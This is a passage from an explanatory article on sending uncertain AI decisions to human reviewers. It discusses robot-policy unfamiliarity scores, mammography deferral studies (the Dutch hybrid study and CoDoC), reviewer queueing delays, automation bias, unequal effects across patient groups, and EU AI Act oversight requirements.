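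This is weak evidence against the scores, because there was little for them to predict. After the extra training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation. Ranking situations by the supervisor's advantage in one attempt and testing that ranking on the other two gave a gain of only 0.27.

The researchers therefore altered the inputs, for instance by rewording the instruction, dimming the light or blacking out the robot's wrist camera. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and trained the supervisor on the same kinds of alteration. The within-task gain for the variance of the features before the action output rose to 0.46. This was 0.06 higher than the ensemble's gain, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.10 for the difference.

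Most of the benefit came from a few alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the primary in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the primary in 13%. Moving the other camera hurt both policies about equally, so deferring gained little. When something partly hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the primary.

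Many unfamiliar inputs were harmless. Mild image noise raised the score of a separate detector for the wrist camera without reducing success. Among the alterations that the main score detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 points and others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points. Overall, alterations that were detected more strongly tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79.

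The 0.46 is probably optimistic for a real deployment, because the supervisor was trained on the same kinds of alteration that appeared in the test. Keller and colleagues did not test referral under unfamiliar kinds of failure. They studied one architecture, in simulation, with three seeds and no human reviewers. The supervisor always started each task from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could take over from a robot partway through a mistake.

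### Finding out what is unfamiliar

A reviewer may need to know why the system deferred a case. Keller and colleagues attached separate scores to the camera images, the instruction and the arm's reported position, each computed before the network mixes its inputs. When they shifted the reported position by 3 centimetres, the position score detected every case (AUROC 1.00). The two main scores, computed from late features, had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.62. Someone watching only those two scores would have had little warning of a faulty position sensor.

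The separate scores, by contrast, all failed to flag an instruction that named objects missing from the scene, because the instruction and the scene were each ordinary on their own. The score on the features before the action output detected this mismatch perfectly. An operator would need both kinds of score, because the separate scores help locate a fault and the score before the action output detects unusual combinations.

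A high score can also prompt someone to collect training data, which reduces the need for later deferrals. Keller and colleagues compared ways of choosing which new demonstrations to request over 15 rounds. The policy's final success rate was 65.7% when they chose by the variance of the image and text features, 61.9% when they chose by ensemble disagreement and 54.7% when they chose at random. Part of the advantage came from avoiding repeats, since all 75 requests chosen by variance produced new demonstrations, compared with about 46 of the random ones.

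### Mammograms that only the AI reads

In medicine, researchers can often calculate from old records how well a model and doctors would do together, because doctors have already read every scan. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one such Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. The study used 41,469 screening exams of 15,522 women from Utrecht. The researchers chose thresholds using data from half of the women and tested those thresholds on the other half.

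The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty score was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise two radiologists read the exam, as is standard in the Netherlands. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region, so it is an output-based score and not a last-layer estimate of epistemic uncertainty. According to HealthDay (2025), the researchers had tested eight candidate scores.

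| | Double reading | AI when certain, otherwise double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams for radiologists to read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The uncertainty score separated easier exams from harder ones. The AI's AUC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on exams scored as certain and 0.87 on the rest. Deferring only the uncertain exams to radiologists reduced their workload and left accuracy about the same, but nobody has yet shown how much reading time it would save. If uncertain exams take longer to read, radiologists would save less than 38% of their time.

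RSNA reports that the hybrid system would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The two radiologists had also disagreed about that exam, and a further review settled it. When the AI was certain, it detected 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for double reading. With about ten cancers per 1,000 such exams, a true difference of that size would mean one more missed cancer for roughly every 3,000 exams the AI reads alone. The study was too small to tell whether the difference is real.

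The doctors' actual readings make this a better test than one with a perfect reviewer, particularly because the AI and the doctors struggled with some of the same exams, which limits how much deferral can help. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes where the AI was less certain. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

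### Learning where the clinician does better

The Dutch system deferred when the AI was uncertain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, CoDoC, that instead learns when the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

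CoDoC estimates how the AI and the clinicians perform at each level of the AI's confidence score, separately for people with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates so that they don't depend on a few cases, then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better. For example, if clinicians are right on 85% of the cases that the AI scores at 0.4, and the AI is right on 70%, CoDoC sends those cases to a clinician. At a score of 0.1, the AI might be right on 99.5% and clinicians on 98%, so the AI decides. Another setting controls how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms.

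CoDoC applies the combined-success formula almost directly, with one estimate of sᵢ − pᵢ for each score level. It does not access the AI's internals, so it does not use last-layer features either.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had cancer. In the next table, specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system did not recall.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
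|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version reduced the radiologists' work from 2.1 readings per exam to 0.7. Compared with double reading, it would have found about three more cancers and falsely recalled about 200 fewer women. The version set to find more cancers would have found about 14 more but falsely recalled about 250 more women. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than double reading's because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which would permit more than 1,200 additional false recalls among the healthy women in the study.

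A second test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists had each judged the X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Using CoDoC to decide when to defer to the radiologists improved three of the AI systems but not the two best.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two systems. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of the confidence score and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it hardly improved on the AI alone. The radiologists must sometimes have been right where these systems were wrong, but the confidence score did not distinguish those cases. A score computed from the features might, but the study did not test one.

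CoDoC also helped on mammograms from a different American screening centre, where the AI's own accuracy fell. It improved specificity by 4.9 points over the AI alone and 3.2 points over the radiologists. Tuning the deferral rule required 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The result therefore supports retuning on local data, but it is little evidence for or against using a rule at a new hospital without retuning it.

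The mammography and tuberculosis studies both simulated deferral on old cases, and both teams call for prospective studies. Sweden's MASAI trial was prospective and randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Its AI sorted exams by cancer risk, and at least one radiologist read every exam, so the trial doesn't show what happens when an AI decides alone because its confidence is high.

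### Capacity and delay

Simulations on old records assume that someone reads each deferred case as well, and as promptly, as before. That may not be true when the number of deferrals changes. Suppose a service that works around the clock can review 120 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time to a decision is

average time = 1 / (reviews possible per day − deferrals per day)

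With 100 deferrals a day, the average delay is 0.05 days, or a little over an hour. With 115, only 15% more, it is nearly five hours. With 130, the backlog grows by ten cases a day. A threshold that produces a manageable number of deferrals on average can therefore still cause long delays during a busy week or after a change of scanner.

The operator then has to raise the threshold, accept the delay or hurry the reviewers. If hurrying lowers their accuracy on the deferred cases from 90% to 75%, the gain in the running example falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5.

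The harm from delay depends on the system. A few hours hardly matter for a screening mammogram, but for an aircraft near the runway, a correct answer that arrives ten seconds late may be useless. In that case, sᵢ should be the chance of a correct answer in time. If no reviewer can respond quickly enough, the system needs a safe default action, such as aborting the landing, and the outcome of that action should be compared with the outcome of trusting the model.

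People can also misuse deferral by manipulating uncertainty signals to deny service while keeping the model accurate, as Rabanser shows. A lender, for example, could make its model appear uncertain about applicants it doesn't want to serve, then leave them waiting for a review. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the lender ran the model as stated.

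### Reviewers who trust the unflagged cases

In many hospitals, doctors would still see every case, and the uncertainty score would only mark some for extra attention. Those marks can change how carefully doctors look at the unmarked cases.

Suppose a radiologist in the running example reviews all 10,000 answers without marks and corrects 80% of the model's 500 errors, leaving 100. With marks, the radiologist corrects 95% of the 300 errors in marked cases but only 20% of the 200 errors in unmarked cases, because they trust the model there. That leaves 15 + 160 = 175 errors. The marks make the overall result worse, even though the score ranks errors well and the radiologist does better on the marked cases.

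These figures are invented, but the concern is realistic. Dvijotham and colleagues cite evidence that AI advice can bias clinicians without their noticing. Their simulation leaves out this effect because it assumes clinicians and the AI interpret each case independently. A trial could measure the effect by comparing how many unmarked errors doctors catch with and without the marks.

When nobody sees the unflagged cases, this effect disappears, but nobody can correct mistakes in them either. A radiologist who receives only difficult scans also sees fewer ordinary ones for comparison and may gradually become worse at recognizing them. Researchers cannot tell whether this happens from records made when the same people read every scan.

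### Who gets deferred

Deferral can improve results on average while making them worse for particular groups. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 cases come from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the system again defers 1,000 cases and catches 300 errors.

| | Error rate before deferral | Cases deferred | Errors caught | Error rate in the answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 of 9,000 (4.0%) | 950 | 297 | 63 of 8,050 (0.8%) |
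| Group B | 140 of 1,000 (14.0%) | 50 | 3 | 137 of 950 (14.4%) |
| Both | 500 of 10,000 (5.0%) | 1,000 | 300 | 200 of 9,000 (2.2%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but group B gets almost none of the benefit, and the error rate on its answered cases rises slightly. This happens when the model is confidently wrong about group B, perhaps because it learned a rule that works only for group A.

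In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that abstention raised average accuracy across five image and text datasets but could widen the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. The problem was worst where the models relied on misleading correlations. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstention helped all the groups.

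Freezing the earlier layers makes that remedy harder, because the operator can retrain only the output layer. If the features no longer distinguish the group B cases that the model gets wrong, a last-layer score cannot distinguish them either.

Deferral can also narrow a gap if the reviewers do better than the model on a group for which it performs badly. In the English mammography data, the AI gave more false alarms than radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams, although it was not given their ages, and this removed much of the difference. It still did not outperform the radiologists for that group.

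People in the groups whose cases the system defers most often may have to wait longer. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. These women would still have received the usual double reading, so they would have been worse off only if the queue grew. Deferring a loan or benefit application may leave the applicant without money for weeks. An operator therefore has to compare deferral rates, waiting times and final error rates across groups, as well as the system's accuracy on the cases it answers.

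### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

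The article doesn't require a system to compute an uncertainty score, and it sets no error rate, coverage or threshold for an uncertainty trigger. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify that level.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system that defers only uncertain cases can therefore probably comply, but the operator still needs a way to notice anomalies among the cases that nobody reviews. A radiologist can't override a wrong answer on an exam that only the AI reads, so the operator would have to rely largely on regular audits of a random sample to find these anomalies.
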